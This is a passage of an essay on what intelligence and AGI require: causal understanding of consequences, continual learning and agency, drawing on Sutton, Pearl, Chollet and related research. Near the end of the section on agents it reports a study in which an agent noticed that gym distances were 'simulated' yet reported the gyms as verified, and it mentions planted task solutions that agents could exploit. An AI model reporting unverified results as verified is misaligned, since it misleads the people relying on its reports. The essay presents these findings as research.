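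Legg and Hutter's reason for including goals is also weaker than it first appears. They allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. This claim about evidence explains why a tester needs to give an agent a goal, but it leaves open whether a system without goals could be intelligent.

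### Adapting and acquiring skills

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). By this definition, a table that already has every answer is the opposite of intelligent.

"Insufficient" means three things here. The system is finite, so it can process and remember only so much. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and late answers lose value. It is also open, so nobody has restricted in advance what information or tasks it may receive. For example, a bookkeeper might get a strange letter from the tax office on Friday that needs an answer by Monday. No procedure covers it and there isn't time to consider every possibility, so the bookkeeper has to use past experience to write the best answer they can over the weekend.

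Wang defines adaptation as a system adjusting its behaviour in light of past experience, within its own lifetime. The adjustment counts even if it fails. If the bookkeeper sets money aside based on the last five years' tax bills and the government then rewrites the tax code, the plan was still adaptive. Wang does not count a machine with a "constant and invariant ability" as intelligent, however many problems it solves. Block's machine meets neither of Wang's conditions, because it has no gaps in its knowledge and never adjusts its behaviour.

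Legg and Hutter had already rejected an earlier version of this definition because they considered it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include resource limits. They argued that if every real system has limits, the definition needn't mention them, and if some new kind of computer had none, it would be odd to deny that it was intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Wang replied that all intelligence tests have time limits, and that people don't usually think it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best. The rat is not a counterexample to Wang's definition, because both the rat and the human would have to manage with too little knowledge and time. The unlimited computer is a real test of the definition, and whether people call it intelligent will depend on whether they care about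 what a machine can do or how it copes with limited knowledge and time.

The more awkward consequence of Wang's definition is that results hardly matter. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because we use the word "intelligence" that way for animals and human experts. This seems right, since it would be strange to call someone intelligent who conscientiously adjusted to experience but still got nearly everything wrong.

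Wang does not claim that the definition is the only correct one. He distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets a goal for research. A good working definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple, and different projects may reasonably choose different ones. If so, a researcher can choose to build only adaptive systems, but that choice doesn't show that it is wrong to call a non-adaptive system intelligent.

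François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, also bases his definition on learning, but still ties it to results. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from what it had met before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) gives a rough version of the measure, in which the speed at which a system acquires skills is divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed.

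Suppose two people who have never played chess reach the same standard, one after 200 games and the other after 1,000. Other things being equal, the first showed more intelligence. A program that becomes stronger than both after ten million games has more skill but may have less intelligence. Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence" and argues that with unlimited experience or built-in knowledge, developers can get high skill at any number of tasks from a system that hardly generalises. The prewritten table is the extreme case, since it scores perfectly without acquiring any skill.

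This is the best argument so far for making learning part of the definition. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about people: a test of knowledge may underrate someone who learns very well but had little schooling. But one can accept the example and still treat learning as only one sign of intelligence, as a speaker does in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024). The speaker calls efficient skill acquisition "a manifestation of intelligence" but doubts that such a broad notion reduces to it. An experienced surgeon who has become slow to learn new skills would score poorly on Chollet's measure, but few patients would deny that the surgeon's good judgement in the operating theatre was intelligent.

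Chollet's definition also does not require continual learning. Someone who could learn any game in an hour but forgot it by the next morning would still acquire skills very efficiently. Similarly, a language model can learn an invented card game within one conversation without retaining it afterwards. A system could also score well by training separately for each new skill, provided that the training was short and needed few examples. The definition does not require the system to choose any goals either, since someone else can set all the tasks.

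### Sutton's argument

None of these four definitions clearly requires all three conditions. Richard Sutton's argument does. He set it out in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, and it can be put in six steps:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy said. A system without goals merely behaves.
2. A goal has to concern the world outside the system. Predicting the next word is not a goal, because the prediction has no influence on what comes next.
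3. To achieve goals, a system must know what will follow from its actions. It learns this by predicting what will happen, seeing what does happen and changing when it is surprised.
4. The world is too big for anyone to supply all this knowledge in advance, so the system has to go on learning throughout its life.
5. Large language models learn from what people have written. They have no goals in this sense, do not predict how the world will respond to them, and do not change when something unexpected happens.
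6. Therefore large language models are not intelligent.

Sutton also described the kind of system he would build instead, which has four parts. A policy chooses what to do, and a perception component tracks the present situation. A value function predicts how well things will turn out in the long run. When a chess player captures a piece, for example, this prediction rises, and the rise reinforces the move long before the game is won. A transition model predicts what each action will lead to. All four parts learn from a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and store what they learn in the weights.

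Steps 1 and 2 make agency part of the definition of intelligence. Steps 3 and 4 are a causal claim about what it takes to succeed in a world like ours. The claim is plausible, since no developer could have trained a model in advance on one supplier's habit of billing twice. But if a system with goals somehow succeeded everywhere without further learning, step 4 would be false and the system would still be intelligent by step 1. Sutton gives a stronger formulation in Patel's interview, where he says intelligence is about taking the stream of experience and "altering the actions to increase the rewards in the stream". On that wording, a system that never alters its actions isn't intelligent, whatever it achieves. But Sutton doesn't argue separately for the stronger wording, so someone who accepts only McCarthy's definition has no reason to adopt it.

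Step 5 is the most vulnerable to new developments in AI. It applies better to a model that has only learned to predict text than to one that has also had reinforcement learning and now works in a loop with tools. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he distinguished mathematics from the physical world, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of physical actions. The proofs that AI systems found in autumn 2026 are therefore not counterexamples to his argument. An agent that repairs software or runs a shop is a better test, since its actions change what it observes next.

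Sutton has previously been less strict about what counts as having a goal. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, he proposed in a 2016 essay that a system has a goal whenever it is useful for an observer to think of it as having one. Many people already find it useful to think of AI agents this way. Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that he estimates language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with step 1, under which a system without goals has no intelligence.

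The argument does not favour today's alternatives to language models either. In a lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton said that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms cannot learn continually. He takes his examples of intelligence from nature instead. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top. Patel objected that people in the Arctic could never have worked out alone how to hunt seals and prepare the meat safely, and had to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed, but thought imitation was a small addition to trial and error.

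Sutton's argument is about what any intelligence needs. Even if it is sound, it leaves out the breadth that separates general intelligence from a squirrel's. A squirrel meets every requirement in the argument, because it has goals, anticipates some results of its actions and learns all its life, but it can't do accounts or prove theorems.

The table below shows what each definition requires for a system to count as intelligent or highly intelligent. Sutton's row uses the stronger formulation.

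| Definition | Understanding consequences | Continual learning | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Not required | Not required | Ability to achieve goals |
| Legg and Hutter | Only as far as it earns reward | Only as dependence on past observations | Acting for a reward set from outside |
| Wang | Predicting from past experience | Required | Handling tasks, which others may set |
| Chollet | Only as far as the tasks need it | New skills, which need not last | Not required |
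| Sutton | Required | Required | Required |

### What "AGI" first meant

Critics of recent claims about AGI say the term originally meant something closer to Sutton's definition than to high test scores. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that the original meaning stayed broadly stable for many years before companies and others weakened it.

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud used it for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. This description includes learning, since the systems acquire knowledge, but it is otherwise about performance and doesn't require a system to have its own goals.

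In the early 2000s, Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a book title. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the collection *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007. Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. So Legg and Goertzel, who helped establish the term, both thought of intelligence as something an agent has.

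Wang, who also wrote about AGI with Goertzel in 2007, explains why some AI researchers wanted a new name for their work. The founders of AI had hoped to build machines comparable to the human mind. After several ambitious projects failed, most of the field turned to narrower problems, and for a long time talk of "thinking machines" did not seem respectable. Researchers who still had the original aim used the word "general" to set their work apart from special-purpose programs. Many of them thought that a general system would differ in kind from any collection of narrow ones. But Wang says that none of the new labels, including AGI, had a commonly accepted working definition.

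The critics are therefore right that early AGI researchers emphasised systems that could cope with what their designers had not foreseen. A list of benchmark scores would probably not have satisfied those researchers. The claim that there was a stable original standard is much weaker, since Gubrud, Goertzel and Wang each described something different. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which supports their case especially poorly. They object to definitions based on behaviour, but this is one, and a big enough lookup table would satisfy it. It also defines machine intelligence in general, not AGI.

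## Understanding the consequences of actions

Sutton argues that a system must know what its actions will cause. This differs from knowing which things usually occur together, and a system that confuses the two can predict very well and still give disastrous advice.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severe cases. Its doctors gave a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

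| Patients | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| All | 500 | 335 (67%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |

Treated patients did better than untreated ones among both the severe and the mild cases. But they did worse overall, because the doctors had mainly treated people who were already likely to die.

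The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cases like this into three levels. The first, association, covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another. If all we know about a patient in the records is whether they had the treatment, their chance of having survived is 67% if they did and 80% if they didn't. An insurer who only wants to guess which of these patients died can use those figures without adjusting them.

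Questions of intervention ask what would happen if we set something by acting on it. Pearl writes this with the word "do". If the hospital treated everyone, half the patients would be severe cases with a 60% chance of survival and half would be mild cases with a 95% chance:

P(survival | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 77.5%

P(survival | do(don't treat)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 65%

At present 73.5% of all patients survive. A manager who saw only the bottom row of the table might withdraw the treatment, and survival would fall to 65%.

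The calculation is correct only if severity is the one thing that influenced both who got the treatment and who survived. This is an assumption about causes, and more records of the same kind wouldn't prove it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a general theorem that even complete knowledge of the associations is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

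A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. For example, would a severe patient who was treated and died have lived without the treatment? Even knowing that 60% of severe patients would survive if all were treated, and 40% if none were, is not enough to answer this. Those rates would result if 40% survive either way, 20% survive only with treatment and 40% die either way, in which case she would have died anyway. They would also result if 60% survive only with treatment and 40% survive only without it, in which case the treatment killed her.

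Acting on the world doesn't automatically reveal what an action does, as the example of the doctors shows. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) counts a tool-using language model's actions as interventions in Pearl's sense only if the model sets the variable by its own choice, independently of whatever would normally determine it. The doctors' choices depended on severity, so their records mix up the effect of the treatment with the effect of being very ill.

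A system understands the consequences of its actions to the extent that it can predict what would happen if it took each of the actions open to it, including actions it has never tried. This definition puts the condition at the level of intervention, which covers questions such as whether to send an invoice in December or January. Counterfactuals are useful for assigning blame and learning from mistakes, but a system can choose well without being able to say what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment.

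Researchers often describe this condition as needing a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use this term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Here it means an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including what would happen if it acted differently.

### Whether language models predict what will happen

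Sutton denies that large language models have a world model in this sense. He told Patel that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. People have models of the world, but in his view a system does not build one just by mimicking what people say.

Patel objected that a language model, if asked, will predict what a user is likely to say next. Sutton accepted that the model would answer properly, but he didn't consider the answer a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not be surprised or change if the user said something else. Patel then suggested that predicting the next word and updating on the surprise was exactly how these models work. Sutton replied that the next word is what the model should output, which makes it an action rather than the world's response.

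Sutton's point about surprise depends on what has to change when a model is surprised. If the weights must change, a model with fixed weights can never be surprised, but then Sutton is asking for continual learning, which is a separate condition from understanding consequences. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories and still know that a dropped cup will break. If a change of behaviour within the task is enough, researchers can test for surprise. Patel gave the example of a model working on a mathematics problem, which will sometimes write that its approach is wrong and start again with another.

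Sutton's claim that the models only learn what people would say also understates what is in the text, much of which records what happened after somebody did something. Knowing how chemicals and computers behave helps a model predict the last line of a laboratory report, or what a computer printed after a certain command. The model is still learning from people's actions rather than its own, but the words it has to predict depend partly on what those actions caused.

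In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel granted that developers do not specifically train language models to predict how their own actions will affect the world. But he thought "world model" should be defined by what a system with one can do, not by the process supposedly needed to build one. He also argued that what a model of human text is called matters less than whether it helps a system learn from real results. He thought reinforcement learning could not have produced the models that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad unless developers had first trained them on human text.

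Chen and colleagues similarly reply in *Nature* that having a world model only requires being able to correctly predict what would happen if things were different. A language model can do this, since it predicts that a glass dropped on a tile floor will shatter and a pillow will not.

How a system acquired an ability doesn't settle whether it has it. But the example of the glass and the pillow is a very easy test. People have written about broken glasses so often that a system could get the answer from associations between words. The example also only asks for an answer, without having the system act. A better test would give the system something whose behaviour no text describes, and let it act.

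### Models that take their own words as evidence

Sutton's remark that a model's next word is an action points to a real technical problem. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, showed that a perfect predictor of an expert's behaviour can fail badly when it acts in the expert's place.

In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program learns from records of the expert's choices, but not of what the expert knew. If the program observes the expert opening box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is in box 1.

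Now the program has to choose a box itself, without information about where the prize is, so it picks 1 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose it picks box 1. In all the records, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there. The program treats its own guess as if it were the expert's informed choice, so it predicts that it is certain to win, when its real chance is still one half.

In symbols, the program calculates P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = 1, when it should calculate P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2. Both calculations start with the initial probability that the prize is in box 1, but the mistaken one also counts the choice of box as evidence, because an expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues say that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

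The mistake can persist over many rounds. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time. They ran two kinds of imitator for twenty rounds, three times each. The imitator that counted its own choices as evidence settled on the best machine once and on a bad machine twice. In one of the bad runs, it played the same machine almost every time and won only 5 of the 20 rounds. The imitator that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines at first, but was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs.

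The same thing can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, and the assistant agrees that the menu has tacos instead, but when the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers again. In human text, a sentence like "cheeseburgers are on the menu" usually comes from someone who has seen the menu, so the assistant treats its own guess as evidence of what is on the menu.

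The result assumes that the expert knows something the imitator can't see, and that the imitator learns only to predict the records. If the imitator's observations soon reveal the missing information, the error is negligible. Training can also remove the error if the imitator chooses its own action and an expert then shows what they would have done in that situation. Records alone aren't enough for this, because they don't include the expert's response to the imitator's mistakes. Standard reinforcement learning methods already treat actions as interventions.

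This example shows that a system can predict recorded behaviour well without understanding consequences. Understanding may still matter for other kinds of performance, since the deluded imitator won less money.

Some evidence suggests that current models give their own words too much weight. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model while it was reasoning about its next move on a grid, and inserted a sentence saying that, on looking again, a different move was correct. When the model had previously given the move it went on to make less than a 70% chance, the inserted sentence always switched its preference. Even when the model had given that move at least a 95% chance, the sentence switched its preference 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form had much less effect. This resembles the problem that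 Ortega and colleagues describe, but it is not a clear case of it, because a conclusion in a model's reasoning usually summarises some work and trusting it is often sensible.

### What capable agents must have learned

Some researchers instead assume that an agent performs well and ask what it must have learned to do so.

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned a causal model of the environment. A stallholder who decides each morning whether to stock umbrellas or ice cream illustrates how such a proof can work. The stall earns the same amount whenever the stock suits the weather, so the stallholder should stock umbrellas if rain is more likely than not.

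Suppose we ask what the stallholder would do if somebody forced it to rain on a certain share of days, chosen at random, and left the other days alone. The stallholder says ice cream for any share below 37.5% and umbrellas for any share above it. At the switching point, rain must be exactly as likely as not. If p is the natural chance of rain, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 20%. By asking about interventions on clouds, wind and so on, we can also work out which of them affect the others. Richens and Everitt show that for almost every environment of the kind they consider, an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the whole causal model of whatever affects its success.

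Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent makes the best possible decision after any change in a very large set, which includes changes to every variable in the environment and random mixtures of them.
- It knows what has changed, but can't retrain. (An agent that manages without being told must know at least as much.)
- The best decision depends on the environment, so no single choice is always right.
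- The agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its success. The stallholder's stock, for example, has no effect on the weather.

If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, we can still recover an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on the patients, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

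They summarise the result as "no robust control without 'understanding'". But the fourth assumption means the theorem is about understanding how the world works, not the consequences of the agent's own actions. They expect it can be extended to agents that change their environment.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that do act on their surroundings. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions don't change over time. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. The theorem also assumes that the agent's chance of achieving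 each such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate of how likely any action is to lead to any result. If the true probability is P, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door half the time (P = 0.5), and that the agent's success rate is at least 80% of the best possible (δ = 0.2). The estimate of P is within 0.25 of the truth if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, which is not very informative, but within 0.025 if it can handle goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that can carry out longer tasks must therefore have learned more accurately what its actions do.

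The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. We might ask the robot to make the door open either at most 40 times in 100 presses or more than 40 times. If the robot is good at achieving goals, its choice shows which result is more likely, and by varying the number we can estimate the probability that a press opens the door. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can't infer anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that only has to achieve goals with its next action, even if those choices are always the best possible.

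They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because it always failed completely at some goals. But as it learned to handle longer goals, the estimates recovered from its choices became more accurate at about the rate the theorem would predict. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to environments that the agent can see only in part.

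Both theorems imply that an agent that does well enough over a wide enough range of goals or changes must have a world model, whatever its design and however it was trained. This is a problem for Sutton, who infers from the way language models learn that they lack a world model. It also helps anyone who wants to define general intelligence by performance and still hold that understanding consequences is necessary, because an agent that passes a demanding enough test of performance would already meet that condition.

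But nobody has shown that a real system performs as well as the theorems assume. A high average score on a benchmark doesn't guarantee performance on every goal of a certain length. The theorems also assume a finite, unchanging environment, whereas the real world changes and isn't finite in any useful sense. We therefore can't infer from GPT-6 Astra's test results that it has an accurate model of the world. We also can't infer from an agent's failure at long tasks that it lacks such a model. As Richens and colleagues point out, it may have learned how its environment works but be bad at planning.

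The theorems also use a weak definition of having a world model. They show that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. A giant table listing the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy the second theorem, so by this definition the robot version of Block's machine contains a very accurate world model.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

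Pearl argued that a system which only fits patterns to observed data remains at the first of the three levels, association, whatever objective it optimises. If he is right, training on text could never teach a model to reason about actions.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this with a small artificial world of five variables, A to E. Some variables influenced others, and the pattern of influences changed every time. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what happened to the rest. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best action. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from records of what it did, but never acted during training.

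The records covered 1,277 different patterns of influence, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in tests where D was part of the strongest influence on E. It ran its own experiments, found the new connection and used it to get nearly the best possible reward. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler strategies, including one based on correlations and one that repeated whichever action had worked best so far.

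The network did much worse when it could only watch the variables change by themselves, so it needed to intervene to discover the new pattern. It also needed varied training. When the records contained 428 patterns, it coped less well with new ones, and with 195 it did badly. The network had learned a general method for finding out what causes what, but it knew nothing about a new case until it applied the method.

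Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that was trained only to predict text. In one task, one of an object's three features (colour, shape or texture) determined whether choosing it earned a reward. The model could change one feature at a time to find out which one mattered. It first read four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. It could then succeed when the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

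This is a good reply to Pearl's conclusion, although it doesn't contradict the mathematics behind it. Text describes many experiments and their results, so it isn't purely observational. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. Their evidence comes only from tiny worlds with very few possible experiments, and the language model needed a lot of help. But the evidence shows that a system can learn how to investigate consequences without having acted before.

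### Whether current agents foresee and notice results

Today's agents work in much richer settings, such as websites, software projects and simulated homes. According to *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), they often struggle to anticipate what their actions will do. *WMLLM* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language models predicted the next few events well but were less reliable over longer sequences.

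Even small errors add up over a long sequence of steps. If an agent predicts the result of each step correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will predict ten steps in a row correctly only about 11% of the time. In practice, an agent sees the result of each step before taking the next, so it can often recover from a bad prediction if it notices the mistake.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on how they choose actions, and that the ability to model their environments is a crucial missing piece. It describes a language model trained to simulate those environments. *WMLLM* and *Reinforcement World Model Learning* use surprise as a training signal. In *WMLLM*, the model predicts the consequences of a proposed solution before trying it, and learns partly from its prediction error. This is close to what Sutton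 said was missing, except that the learning happens during training. It weakens his claim that language models can't learn from the results of their actions, but not his complaint that they stop learning once in use.

The evidence on whether agents notice surprising results during use is less encouraging. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions to tasks where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, agents saw documentation stating that a command "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90% of attempts, but took advantage of it in fewer than 7%.

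Some agents that ignored a planted answer may have been declining to cheat. But Engländer and colleagues also found that the set-ups which made agents most likely to use the planted solutions produced the best results on the ordinary versions of the tasks. This suggests that responding to unexpected discoveries is a useful general ability, and that the agents they tested had too little of it. The study came out in April 2026, five months before GPT-6 Astra.

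*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) examined failures in longer tasks. In 68 of the failed runs (72%), the agents had received evidence against their mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. They acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent checking information about gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents often made a new plan when something went wrong, but the new plan was usually based on the false belief that had caused the problem.

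These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents notice a mistake and go on to succeed. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) found that in successful runs of the game ARC-AGI-3, language models later corrected 451 of their 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked, about the same proportion as people (11 of 15). So current agents can be surprised in the sense that matters for a task, but not reliably.

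Agents seem to fail partly because they don't update their beliefs, even though they can often work out what to do once those beliefs are correct. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined cases in which agents had ignored an observation. When researchers corrected the agents' beliefs about the environment by hand, the agents succeeded markedly more often.

### What understanding adds to accurate prediction

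Suppose that two programs advise the hospital. One stores the overall survival rates, 77.5% if everyone gets the treatment and 65% if nobody does. The other stores how survival depends on severity and treatment. Both give the right answer today. Next year the hospital admits more mild cases, and only 20% of its patients are severe. The first program still gives last year's figures, while the second calculates that 88% will survive with treatment (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.95) and 80% without it (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.90).

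It is natural to say that only the second program understands what the treatment does. That understanding also makes its predictions more accurate in new circumstances, such as a hospital with a different mix of patients.

Understanding consequences also includes being accurate about actions the system doesn't take. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) proves that an agent can hold a false causal belief forever if everything it does produces evidence that fits the belief. For example, a bookkeeper who believes that customers pay late bills only when reminded on a Tuesday might send every reminder on a Tuesday. The customers pay, and the bookkeeper never finds out that any other day would work as well. We could check every prediction the bookkeeper has acted on without finding a mistake. To expose the false belief, someone has to ask what would happen if a reminder went out on a Thursday, or send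 one that day.

Understanding must also affect what the system does. The agent that noted the distances were simulated had the relevant information and might well have passed a written test on it, but it did not change its report. If a person behaved like this, we would say they hadn't grasped what the information meant. This failure is also visible in performance, but a test would have to let the system act rather than only answer questions.

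None of this is a reason to treat understanding as something beyond performance, but it does count against narrow tests. Written questions like the one about the glass and the pillow can't distinguish a system that knows what its actions do from one that has absorbed what people say about them. A performance definition that includes long tasks, unfamiliar circumstances and real choices can come much closer to distinguishing them. Understanding consequences, the first condition, is then part of what the test measures.

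Some people will still deny that a system understands anything if its answers come from the wrong kind of process, such as looking them up in a table that lists the best action for every situation. They are requiring the system to derive its answers from something more compact and general than a list, which is a reasonable thing to mean by "understanding". But people who judge understanding by performance already had to add a similar requirement because of Block's example, and a language model with fixed weights can meet it.

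## Learning that continues after training

Fixed weights are a more obvious obstacle to continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience during use, without a separate training phase. But "learning" has several meanings, and a model with fixed weights can learn in some of those senses.

### Four kinds of learning

Suppose an AI bookkeeping assistant finds out in March that a supplier tends to bill twice for the same delivery. The discovery could affect its later work in four ways:

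- The software that runs the assistant could adjust the model's weights at once, making the model more likely to check this supplier's invoices.
- The model could use the discovery for the rest of the conversation, which is in-context learning. The model itself keeps nothing between messages, but the harness stores the conversation and sends it back with each new message.
- The assistant could write "check this supplier for duplicate bills" in a file, and the harness could include that note in the model's input in April.
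- The developer could collect records from many firms, train a new version of the model on them and release it in the autumn. Such periodic retraining is unlikely to teach the model about one small supplier.

A model's weights can change without any lasting effect. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2025), Akyürek and colleagues trained some extra weights in a language model on altered versions of the examples that came with a puzzle, then gave it the puzzle itself. This made the model up to six times as accurate, but they started afresh for the next puzzle. Information can also last without any change to the weights, for example in a file that is kept for years.

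### Agents that never stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers usually treat learning as finding a solution. A program that has mastered the game of Go, for example, can stop learning. They wanted to define an agent that never stops, and their definition has four parts:

- An agent λ (lambda) is, much as in Legg and Hutter's measure, a rule that turns the history h so far into probabilities for the next action.
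- The basis Λ_B is a set of agents that we choose as a reference.
- A learning rule σ (sigma) picks one member of the basis after each history. The basis "generates" λ if some learning rule reproduces everything that λ does, so that λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that could occur.
- The agent "reaches" the basis if it could settle on one member for good. In symbols, there is some history h and some member λ_B such that λ(hh′) = λ_B(hh′) for every possible continuation h′.

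An agent is a continual learner, relative to a basis, if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis.

Suppose a stallholder decides each morning how many umbrellas to stock. The basis contains every rule of the form "stock n umbrellas every day". A stallholder who experiments for a month and then stocks six a day forever has reached the basis. A stallholder who always stocks the number that customers asked for the day before will keep switching between rules in the basis as long as demand keeps changing, and is therefore a continual learner.

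But if we had put the rule "stock what customers asked for yesterday" into the basis, the same stallholder, behaving the same way, would be a member of the basis with nothing left to search for. Abel and colleagues prove that we can see any agent as searching through infinitely many different bases, and they accept that an agent may be a continual learner relative to one basis and not another. They suspect that any definition of continual learning needs some arbitrary point of reference, but add that engineering often provides a natural one, such as all the possible settings of a neural network's weights.

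The table below applies the definition to the four kinds of learning. The basis is the same software, including any memory file, with every possible setting of the weights.

| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | Continual learning on this basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights during use | Weights | Until later changes undo it | Yes, if the system never settles |
| In-context learning | The model's input | Until the text drops out of the input | No |
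| External memory | Stored text | Until someone deletes or replaces it | No |
| Periodic retraining | Weights, between versions | Until a later version loses it | Not for any single version |

In-context learning and external memory fail because one setting of the weights produces all the behaviour, however much it varies. They can pass if we choose a different basis, in which every member has the same weights but always works from its own fixed text. An assistant that keeps revising its notes will never settle on any of these members. Periodic retraining also passes if we count the developer and the whole series of models as one agent, and the developer never stops retraining. Under this definition, whether a model with a notebook learns continually therefore depends on what we choose to hold fixed.

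The definition also omits improvement, which most people would consider essential to learning. A vending machine that alternates daily between offering two umbrellas and ten, whatever customers want, learns nothing. But because it never settles on a number, the definition counts it as a continual learner relative to the basis of constant numbers.

Abel and colleagues define a continual learning problem as one where all the best-performing agents are continual learners. In their example, a program moves around a small grid with rewards and obstacles. At every step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the grid will switch to another of its ten versions, and the program isn't told when this happens. One learning program kept adjusting at a constant rate, while another gradually reduced its adjustments to zero. Over 250 runs, the program that kept adjusting earned more reward on average. They call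 this result unsurprising, but it shows that the value of continual learning depends on the agent's environment.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that our world calls for continual learning. The paper develops an idea that Javed had presented a year earlier. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the hypothesis is that an agent is often hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the world it has to deal with. Such an agent can't store the best response to every situation, so it will eventually meet situations that its fixed knowledge doesn't cover. If general competence includes coping with those situations, a generally competent agent has to keep learning.

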